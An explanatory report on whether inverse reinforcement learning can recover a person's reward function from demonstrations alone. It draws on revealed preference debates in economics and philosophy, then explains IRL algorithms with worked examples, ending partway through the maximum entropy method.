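# Whether demonstrations can stand in for stated preferences when learning a reward function

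## The question and the argument behind learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from how they behave. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and researchers have since applied IRL to robots, self-driving cars and drivers' choice of routes. Its appeal is that people don't have to say what they want, because ideally their behaviour shows it.

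Inferring what people want from their behavior does not always work. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of a person waiting to cross a busy intersection while standing in the bike lane. The person may want to be there. Or they may not have noticed the lane, or may not know what the markings mean, and would step back at once if someone pointed it out. An observer who assumes the person knows about bike lanes could conclude that they are trying to get hit by a bicycle. The behavior alone fits either explanation, but one question would settle the matter in a few seconds.

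### Situations, actions and rewards

Work on IRL usually describes the person's circumstances as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP has a set of situations *s*, called states, and a set of actions *a*. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the person got there. The reward function R(s, a) gives the numerical reward the person receives for taking *a* in *s*. (Some authors let the reward depend on the situation alone, or on the next situation as well.) The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as about 3.5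 if it comes ten steps later.

A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Its value is the total discounted reward that a person following it can expect:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In chess, the reward is easy to specify as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that played themselves under that rule became stronger than any human. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person took in them. The observer also knows the possible situations and actions, and the transition function.

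A person who wants to stand in the bike lane has a reward function R that favours standing there, while a person who doesn't know about the lane has in mind a transition function in which bicycles do not come through that strip of road. The recorded behaviour can be the same in both cases.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the behaviour

Imitation learning skips the reward function and trains a system to do what the demonstrator did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a policy directly to pairs of situations and actions. This requires no assumption that the actions were good, but it runs into trouble in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car cannot follow an expert driver's recorded path, because the traffic is different each time. In their experiments on a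 128 by 128 grid, the simplest copying rule repeated the expert's action in any cell where one was recorded and picked at random everywhere else. A reward function can help in those other cells, because a planner can use it to compute which actions would earn the most reward. Similarly, in an example from Rane and colleagues, an observer who infers from meals at home that a person dislikes spinach can predict what that person will order in a restaurant.

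*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a robot experiment by Fu and colleagues that illustrates the difference between imitating behavior and learning a reward function. A simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to move by imitation failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. When the disabled ant was retrained using a reward function learned in a form meant to carry over between environments, it developed a new crawling gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

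Economists want reward functions for much the same reason. Denmark has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rates have varied so little that past sales hardly show what buyers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists inferred the preferences of Danish car owners from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what those owners would do under other rates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that assessing a tax on financial transactions likewise requires knowing investors' preferences for trading, not just how they trade today. Such predictions can sometimes be tested, and Rawat and Rust mention field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

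A reward function may also allow a system to outperform the demonstrator. A system that faithfully copies a mediocre driver will also drive in a mediocre way, but a planner given the driver's goals may achieve them more fully if it has more computing power or better reflexes.

Abbeel and Ng call it a presupposition of reinforcement learning that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This is plausible, but it concerns the right reward function. Rawat and Rust warn that if researchers infer rewards from city driving without separating the driver's preferences from the way city traffic behaves, the resulting car may do well in the city and badly in the countryside. Such a reward would transfer hardly better than a copy of the driver's behavior.

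### Why watch when one could ask

Writing down a reward function directly is hard, as driving shows. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function has to give each of these a weight. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Alexander (2018) asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Although Abbeel and Ng can both drive, they did not believe they could specify the weights. They concede that the true reward is easy to name in English, and suggest "personal happiness", but nobody can program a car with that. In practice, engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

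Even a precise goal can leave out what matters. Rawat and Rust cite a study of racing in which systems rewarded for lap time matched human speed but handled the car in a fundamentally different way. Lap time is a clear objective, but the human drivers were evidently weighing other things too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the 2000 paper, argues more generally in *If We Succeed* (2022) that there is very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games.

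Behaviour, by contrast, is plentiful. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent without any interviews with travellers, who could not have stated those parameters themselves.

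In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls human behaviour the "ultimate source of information about human preferences". He uses "behaviour" broadly, and in *If We Succeed* he includes commands, requests and permissions along with choices and inaction. On that reading, a person who says "I prefer the scenic route" has supplied behavioural evidence, so the principle is close to trivial and doesn't imply that watching people can replace asking them. This report examines the narrower claim that records of what people do in a task are enough to learn a reward function, without anything they say about it.

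### The argument in four premises

Put explicitly, the case for that claim runs as follows.

1. The demonstrator acts on stable preferences that a reward function can represent.
2. The behaviour observed is enough to single out that reward function, or at least a set of reward functions that agree wherever anyone will use them.
3. The observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward function into actions.
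4. The observer knows the environment as the demonstrator sees it.

Therefore the observer can work out what the demonstrator wants from demonstrations alone, and nobody has to state it.

Premises 3 and 4 together give the observer a function *f* that takes a reward function and a model of the environment and returns a policy, π = f(R, T). The observer sees π, or a sample of actions from it, and inverts *f* to recover R. Premise 1 guarantees that R exists, and premise 2 guarantees that any rewards recovered this way agree on the cases we care about.

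Premise 1 is a weaker form of the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal can be described as earning as much reward as possible. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among its dogmas. Premise 1 is weaker because it concerns only one demonstrator and one kind of task, but it does require the demonstrator's preferences to be stable. Russell observes that people's preferences change with experience, and asks which version of a person a machine should try to help: the one of 2022, the one of 2035, or some average.

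The second clause of premise 2 makes the argument easier to defend. If two reward functions assign different numbers but lead to the same actions in every environment where they will be used, it does not matter which one the observer finds. How much the functions can differ depends on the range of those environments. For a navigation service that will only suggest routes through Pittsburgh, they need to produce the same routes only in that city, but for a household robot that might end up in any home, they need to match across far more environments.

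Premise 3 is about the behavioural model, which is the observer's assumption about how wants become actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that the common models all assume the demonstrator is optimal, or optimal with some noise. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. An observer who assumes perfect play has to conclude that the player preferred to lose.

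The pedestrian in the bike lane casts doubt on premise 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting in the lane instead of on the pavement saves the person time worth 1 unit, that a collision would be a loss of 100 units, and that the true chance of a collision is 5 in 100. A person who knows this stays on the pavement, because stepping out would gain 1 unit but lose 5 on average. A person who does not know about the lane puts the chance at zero and steps out. If the observer assumes that this second person knows the true chance, standing in the lane makes sense only if a collision is a loss of less than 20 units. The observer must then infer that the person minds collisions far less than they really do, or not at all. The person's preferences and the observer's arithmetic are both sound, so the error comes from the assumption about what the person knows.

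Rane and colleagues note that in standard formulations, the observer knows how the demonstrator's task works and assumes the demonstrator plans with that same knowledge. Some newer methods learn from observed transitions without specifying the transition function. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods have the same problem, because they still rely on the "strong implicit assumption" that people have correct expectations about what their actions will lead to.

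The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If only premise 2 is false, the observer is left with several candidate rewards, and a correct calculation will show this. If premise 3 or premise 4 is false, the observer may infer a single reward function that is wrong, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. More of the same data would not help, because a thousand pedestrians who all overlooked the same faded markings would still appear to like danger.

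### Imitating a task and learning what a person values

How much these failures matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ng and Russell named two purposes, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Skalse and Abate distinguish these purposes by whether the inferred preferences must match the expert's real ones. They must match if the aim is to understand what somebody wants, but not if it is to reproduce an expert's performance, so long as they help to do that.

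Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can perform about as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, R(s) = w · φ(s), where the features φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and the weights w are unknown. The value of any policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time, with later amounts discounted. If a learner finds a policy whose list lies within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to know which of these weights the expert has, and Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm may not recover the true reward.

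Most of the four-premise argument is unnecessary here. The weights need not be unique, and the expert may be choosing badly or in ignorance. But the learner inherits whatever the expert got wrong. If time spent in the bike lane is one of the features, a robot trained this way on the pedestrian will spend about as long in the lane. The guarantee also holds only for the environment in which the expert was acting. A reward function was supposed to have two advantages over a copy, that it carries over to new situations and allows improvement on the demonstrator. This guarantee provides neither, because both require a reward that is right beyond the demonstrations.

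Claims about people's welfare depend most on the learned reward representing the preferences that actually produced the choices. The Danish study concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the inferred preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets a strict general rule that optimising a learned reward is not welfare analysis unless the reward has a structural interpretation, meaning that it represents those preferences.

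Learning what a person values can be a modest or an enormous project. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on a website about AI alignment, describes a narrow system that learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It also describes an ambitious system that has learned a person's very long-run preferences so thoroughly that it could keep pursuing them after the person's death. The essay expresses doubt that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of the cases the ambitious system would have to handle, but it also expresses doubt that narrower learning will be enough once machines make much better long-term plans than people can. The preferences in premise 1 have to stay the same until Tuesday for the appointment, but for the ambitious system they would have to extend to questions that the person has never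 considered and that no demonstration could have covered.

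## What choices reveal about preferences

Economists and philosophers argued about premise 1, the claim that a person acts on stable preferences that a reward function can represent, long before the first IRL algorithm. In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by utility, a number for how much a person likes something, but nobody knew how to measure it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to do without utility and derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. This approach became known as revealed preference theory.

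### Samuelson's axiom

His central restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p*, when a different basket *y* would have cost no more. The purchase reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. The axiom forbids the shopper from ever revealing the opposite: if the same shopper buys *y* at other prices *p′*, then *x* must cost more than *y* at those prices. Writing p · x for the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*:

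if p · y ≤ p · x, then p′ · x > p′ · y.

Basket A holds four apples and two pears, and basket B holds two apples and three pears. In week 1 the shopper buys A. The table gives two versions of week 2, and the shopper buys B in both.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of A | Cost of B | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Week 2, axiom satisfied | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 | B |
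| Week 2, axiom violated | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | B |

When apples double in price, a shopper spending 7 can't afford basket A, so buying basket B isn't evidence against a preference for A. In the other version, the shopper pays 11 for B although A costs only 10. No fixed ranking that puts one basket above the other fits both purchases.

The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it allows a shopper to reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Beck credits Hendrik Houthakker with the further restrictions that rule out such cycles. A shopper who satisfies them buys as if maximising some utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives a version for choices from sets of options, which requires that anyone who picks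 an option from a set also picks it from any subset that contains it. A single ranking explains all of a person's choices exactly when those choices obey this rule.

In IRL the demonstrator chooses a policy instead of a basket. Following one policy in one environment is a single choice, and a single choice cannot violate the axiom. Any policy that prescribes one action per situation fits some reward function, such as one that gives 1 to the action the demonstrator takes in each situation and 0 to all the others. So if premise 1 means only that some reward function fits the behaviour, it holds for almost any behaviour, and the observer learns nothing from it about what the demonstrator wants.

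### A pattern, a state of mind, or a person's good

Premise 1 needs a richer notion of preference than that. In the literature, the word can mean at least three things: a choice pattern (the ranking that summarises what someone consistently chooses), a mental ranking (a state of mind that combines with the person's beliefs to produce the choices), or the person's welfare (what is good for them). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, examine the dispute between behaviourists, who take the preferences in economic theory to be choice patterns, and mentalists, who take them to be states of mind.

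A person's choices can be consistent and still not reflect their preferences. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer would probably conclude that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the person ignored the contents and simply likes whatever is on top. In a more extreme example, a man knows what would make him happy but, because of a fault in how he makes decisions, always does what makes him least happy. His choices satisfy every consistency test, but the ranking that explains them is the reverse of his own.

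Some mental rankings never show up in choices. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like it best if both pick *a*, next best if both pick *b*, and least if they differ. A player's choices can reveal that *a* is the better reply to *a* and *b* the better reply to *b*, but not that the player prefers two *a*'s to two *b*'s, because no player controls what the other does. A system that acts on behalf of both players might have to choose between those two outcomes.

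An inferred reward function that fits the data summarises a pattern of choices, which may be enough to predict more of the same behaviour in the same setting. To predict what the person will do in a new setting, the observer wants the reward to represent the person's mental ranking, which stays the same when their surroundings and beliefs change. Premises 3 and 4 would justify that interpretation. Treating the reward as a measure of welfare requires a further assumption, not among the four premises, that people on the whole want what is good for them.

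### Manners and commitments

The economist Amartya Sen objected to inferring people's wants from their choices, and their welfare from their wants. In a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, he complained that economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from their behaviour.

Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* tells of two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed. When the second asks which apple he would have picked, he says the small one. The second boy then asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. *Sen's Apples* treats this as a case of following a social norm at some personal sacrifice. If the first boy had chosen and politely taken the small apple, an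 observer could have inferred that he preferred small apples. A household robot with that reward function would keep serving him small apples even when he ate alone.

Sen calls the more serious motive of this kind commitment, and he distinguishes it from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when the torture ends. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your motive is commitment. A choice may be "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (a phrase from the essay, quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, 2012), and the chooser's own welfare may be just one of them.

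Good manners can also lead people to break the consistency rules. In Sen's 1993 example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would take that same apple if there were a second one. These choices violate Rubinstein and Salant's rule, though the guest is not confused.

The usual reply is that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, and that the guest ranks them consistently. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. Under this definition, the apple example no longer counts against premise 1. I think the definition is reasonable for IRL, but it has a drawback.

 

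A mental ranking that includes manners and principles is no longer a guide to the person's welfare. The observer also has to know beforehand which circumstances might matter. If the reward function has a feature for the size of an apple but none for whether it is the last one, the observer can't learn the guest's rule from any number of choices. But if every circumstance may count, an observer can redescribe any erratic series of choices as consistent, which again makes premise 1 true but trivial.

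*Private and Public Preferences* makes a related point about rioters. Someone who joins a riot against the government reveals that they would rather riot than not, which is a truism. They may not want a change of government, and may have joined only because they believed it was dangerous not to.

### What the chooser believes

Hausman (2000) concludes in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because people choose according to both what they want and what they believe. A choice is therefore evidence of a preference only to someone who already knows the person's beliefs.

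Beck illustrates the argument with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Suppose Sam was choosing from three bowls, and likes avocado best, hummus second and wasabi least by a wide margin. An observer who knows what is in the bowls, and assumes that Sam does too, will conclude that Sam likes wasabi best. As with the pedestrian in the bike lane, seeing Sam repeat the mistake would not reveal it.

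Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) grants that beliefs matter but denies that this defeats the theory. She describes the options as the chooser sees them. Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado cream", and the choice correctly reveals a preference for avocado. Beliefs affect how the options are described, but a preference is still a pattern in what the person chooses, or would choose, among options described that way. Because hypothetical choices count, people can have preferences between things they have never had to choose between.

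Beck quotes two conditions that Thoma sets on the descriptions. A description must fit what the person believes about the available actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature the person perceives that affects their choice. The dinner guest chooses differently when an apple is the last one, so "last apple" goes into the description. The economist doesn't have to find out whether the reason is good manners, fear of the host or superstition.

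This restraint has two advantages. Choices are most of the data that economists have, and on Thoma's view economists do not need to infer a hidden state of mind from them. The theory also does not depend on any particular account of how people make decisions, so it need not change when psychologists revise theirs.

Thoma (2021) goes further and argues that the mental rankings may not exist. In her example, a person drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next morning to keep calm for an important meeting. A single consistent ranking would have to distinguish coffee on a relaxed day from coffee before a meeting, and do the same for every other circumstance that could change her choice. Everyday desires, such as liking the taste of coffee, are much coarser than that, and there is little evidence that people form the finer rankings before they choose. If Thoma is right,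 an observer who recovers a consistent reward function has described what the demonstrator does and would do, but not necessarily any ranking in the demonstrator's mind.

Critics also object that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by bringing many choices under one description, even if it does not name their causes.

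Beck is unconvinced by Thoma's second condition and asks why a description should include only the features that change a person's choice. The obvious answer is that the person cares about those features, but then the economist is using information about motives without calling it that. Beck also thinks mentalists can assume just as little about psychology, by defining a preference by what it causes and leaving open how the brain produces it. If economists have observed someone only on relaxed mornings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea may summarise those observations perfectly but be false as a claim about what produces her choices. Thoma could reply that the function is false on her view too, since the pattern of choices it should describe includes hypothetical choices before a meeting.

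For IRL, the disagreement matters less than the two sides' shared requirement that an observer know how the person saw the options. A recording of Sam's spoon going into the wasabi does not show that Sam mistook it for avocado. Thoma's defence gives revealed preference a coherent definition, but an observer still needs premise 4 to apply it to demonstrations.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

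Behaviour may also reveal beliefs. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) propose starting with choices where the preference is obvious, such as wanting more money. Those choices reveal the person's beliefs, which an observer can compare with the true probabilities. If they differ, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret choices where the preference is less obvious.

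Köszegi and Rabin's simplest example is an imagined person who bets on a fair coin. Let *P* be the probability she gives to tails. The experimenter draws a number *r* between 0 and 1 at random. A bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 1 − *r* if tails comes up, and a bet on heads wins a dollar with probability *r* if heads comes up. She judges her chances of winning to be *P*(1 − *r*) and (1 − *P*)*r*, so the bet on tails is better exactly when *r* is less than *P*. The value of *r* at which she switches from tails to heads is therefore her *P*. If she switches at 0.5 when she has seen no flips, at 0.55 after six heads in a row, and at 0.45 after six tails, she is committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. One could instead attribute her choices to a preference, which Köszegi and Rabin call "wacky", for winning money when the coin lands differently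 from the previous flips.

Suppose someone believes the gambler's fallacy, so she thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. After six heads, she would rather receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads. After six tails she wants the reverse, and before any flips she is indifferent. An observer who knows about her fallacy can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she assigns them to whichever side she thinks is more likely. Her choices would make no sense to an observer who assumed she understood coins. Köszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes such preferences as "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior."

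The method must assume that the value of money does not depend on the event being bet on. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, and will value an extra dollar more in that case, so a bet on a fall may reflect need as well as pessimism. The method must also assume that people are not mistaken in some circumstances. Köszegi and Rabin compare the value of food to someone hungry and to someone full by assuming that hungry people understand what food is worth to them while they are hungry, and that some other good, such as retirement savings, is worth the same in both states. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that mistakes disappear once a person has experienced the options. That is plausible for wasabi, but less so for choices that people make only once or twice in a lifetime.

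The observer must also have the right theory of why a person errs, because the same behaviour can support opposite conclusions about what would be good for them. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now, but asks for them during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have wanted to give birth without them throughout but lacked the self-control, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

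People's choices don't fully reveal their welfare, even when they make no mistakes. Someone who picks candy over an apple might be happiest if offered only the apple, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Choices from a set of options cannot show how the person feels about facing that set. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that any behaviour is compatible with any claim about which circumstances are best for a person, unless the observer adds assumptions that choices cannot test. They are right to add that the conventional approach also needs such assumptions, since "people never make mistakes" is a very strong one.

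A harder problem for IRL is that ordinary demonstrations seldom include bets that separate beliefs from preferences. For example, small investors trade so often that the costs substantially reduce their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overrate the shares they buy. Köszegi and Rabin suggest finding out whether these investors would bet that their new shares will outperform others, but the data sets that documented the overtrading do not contain this information. An experimenter who offers the investors such a bet is asking them a question, with money at stake, rather than only observing them.

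Researchers have used questions about people's preferences to find mistakes in empirical studies. Köszegi and Rabin cite a study in which long-term heroin addicts priced a future dose of a heroin substitute, to be taken at a set time and in a set state of craving. Those who were satiated when they answered offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although both groups were pricing the same future situation and had long experience of it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, a laboratory experiment by Nielsen and a co-author, people first reported which consistency rules they wanted their decisions to obey, then chose between lotteries. Many revised their choices when those choices broke a rule they had endorsed. The experimenters could identify these choices as mistakes because they had asked people which rules they wanted to follow.

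### Preferences that form in the choosing

Correcting for mistakes makes sense if there is a settled preference underneath. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists for assuming that there always is one, as if errors only distorted the wishes of a perfectly rational agent inside each person. A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, without any false belief about either dish. It is not obvious that one choice reveals the diner's real preference and the other is a mistake.

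On one view, people partly construct their preferences when they choose or when somebody asks. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing and pricing seem to draw attention to different features of the bets, and neither is obviously the right measure of what people really prefer.

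A forum post on value learning, *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, applies the idea to machines that try to learn a person's reward function. It suggests that people have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each, and that a complete reward function would have to come from some process of combining them. In its example, a machine asks someone what they really want, and the person answers "money" and confirms it when asked again. A machine that assumes the person already knows their full reward function will then maximise money, while one that treats the answer as a fragment will ask what the person would think of having a lot of money, being unable to buy anything with it, and being despised by everyone.

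If preferences are constructed in this way, premise 1 is false as a general claim, because in some cases there is no stable ranking for the observer to recover. More demonstrations would show more precisely how the diner's choice depends on the layout of the counter, but not which dish a robot should bring to the table. Asking the diner is not necessarily better, since the answer may depend just as much on the wording of the question. But someone who asks can point out the conflict to the diner, who may then resolve it, whereas an observer who only watches has to resolve it for them.

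Premise 1 is more likely to hold in familiar tasks. A commuter who has driven the same roads for years has had time to learn how much they mind traffic, hills and tolls, and may have a stable ranking of routes even if they have no stable ranking of careers or ways to die. An observer can therefore rely on the premise more when both the demonstrations and the later uses of the reward stay close to choices the person has already worked out.

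## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward

A traveller goes to the same town every working day, either by road or by ferry. Over a long record, they take the road on 80 per cent of days and the ferry on 20 per cent. An observer with this record wants to know how much the traveller likes each route.

Most IRL methods use the same loop, which Brown sets out for students in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*. The observer guesses a reward function, computes how a person with that reward would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer. The methods differ in how they measure closeness and how they choose among rewards that fit equally well.

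### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Write π(s) for the action the demonstrator takes in situation *s*, and Q^π(s, a) for the value of taking action *a* now and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, that is, when

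Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every situation *s* and action *a*.

The observer knows π and T, so both sides of each inequality are weighted sums of the unknown rewards. A computer can solve large systems of such inequalities quickly.

Giving every situation the same reward, whether 0 or 7, always satisfies these conditions, because every action is then worth the same. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that makes the demonstrator's action beat the next best one by the widest margin, added up over all situations. The size of the rewards must be capped, because doubling every reward would double the margin. They also added a penalty on large rewards, which favours simple solutions in which most situations have a reward of zero.

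Suppose the traveller always takes the road. With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the rule assigns 1 to the road and −1 to the ferry. It would assign the same numbers whether the traveller loathes boats or finds the road a minute quicker, because the size of the gap depends on the cap, which the observer chose. Ng and Russell describe their rules as heuristics, which is fair, because nothing about the demonstrator makes the widest margin more likely to be the true one.

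*Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) lists optimal or nearly optimal behaviour among the assumptions of this approach. A strictly optimal traveller who sometimes takes the road and sometimes the ferry, in what looks like the same situation, must find them equally good. Under that strict reading, the observer has to give both the same reward, even though the actual traveller takes the road four times as often.

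### Matching what the demonstrator accumulates

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng aimed only to find a policy that performs as well as the expert's. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any policy that matches the expert's feature totals does so, as the opening section explained. They find such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals μ.
2. Find the weights *w*, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin *t*.
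3. If *t* is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

The learner then mixes the policies on its list. At the start of each journey, it picks one at random, using a weight for each policy, and follows it to the end.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops, and worked out how many demonstrations suffice. With *k* features, the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recorded journeys is at least

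m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k / δ).

The number of situations does not appear in this formula. Their grid had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of cells. The formula gives about 100,000 journeys to keep the shortfall to at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95 per cent confidence. That number covers the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer.

A simpler version of the algorithm sets the weights to the expert's totals minus those of the closest mixture found so far. Applied to the traveller, with one feature for taking the road and one for taking the ferry, it can match the traveller's behaviour with weights that favour either option, depending on the policy the learner starts with. The traveller's totals are (0.8, 0.2). If the learner starts with "always take the ferry", whose totals are (0, 1), the weights are (0.8, −0.8), which favour the road.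 The best policy under these weights is to take the road every day, and a mixture of four parts road to one part ferry matches the traveller exactly. If the learner starts with "always take the road" instead, the weights are (−0.2, 0.2), which favour the ferry, and the learner arrives at the same mixture.

The recovered reward can depend on where the search began. This is harmless for imitation, but an observer who wants to know what the traveller prefers needs a method that recovers the same reward from any starting point.

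### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not pick a single reward. Their observer begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The result is a posterior, which gives each reward function a probability in the light of the demonstrations. To calculate it, the observer needs to know how likely a person with reward R would be to take each action. Ramachandran and Amir assume

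P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b)),

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better action.

This behavioural model is called Boltzmann rationality, after a similar formula in physics. Better actions are exponentially more likely, so the person often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. With α = 1, someone choosing between two options picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 5.

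The model allows for the traveller's occasional ferry trips, and it also lets the observer reject the zero reward. Under a reward of zero, the traveller would take the road and the ferry equally often. A record of 80 road trips and 20 ferry trips is more than 200 million times as probable under a reward that gives an 80:20 split. Many rewards still fit the data equally well, including any two that differ only by a constant. Here the observer can see this ambiguity because the posterior stays spread over those rewards.

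The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the observer samples from it with a random walk. At each step the computer proposes a small change to the reward. It always accepts the new reward if its posterior probability is higher than the old one's, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. This takes a lot of computation, because every proposal requires solving the whole decision problem again to obtain Q*. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by walking through values instead of rewards, since computing a reward from values takes much less work than computing values from a reward.

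Brown lists uses of the posterior, such as requesting more demonstrations where the observer is unsure and judging when there are enough. But the posterior's spread reflects only uncertainty about the reward, assuming that the Boltzmann rule and the observer's model of the environment are correct. If either is wrong, more data will narrow the posterior around a wrong reward.

The rule also looks arbitrary at this point. Ramachandran and Amir simply postulate it, and it describes an odd demonstrator, who may make a mistake at the current step but plans as if they will make none afterwards, because Q* assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on.

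### The least committed explanation

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) found a reason for the exponential form. They were modelling real driving, for which the data are "inherently noisy and imperfect". They kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals and addressed the problem that many different patterns of behaviour can have the same totals. For example, a mixture of two extreme policies may have the same totals as a driver who is moderate every day.

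Their rule for choosing among these patterns uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ),

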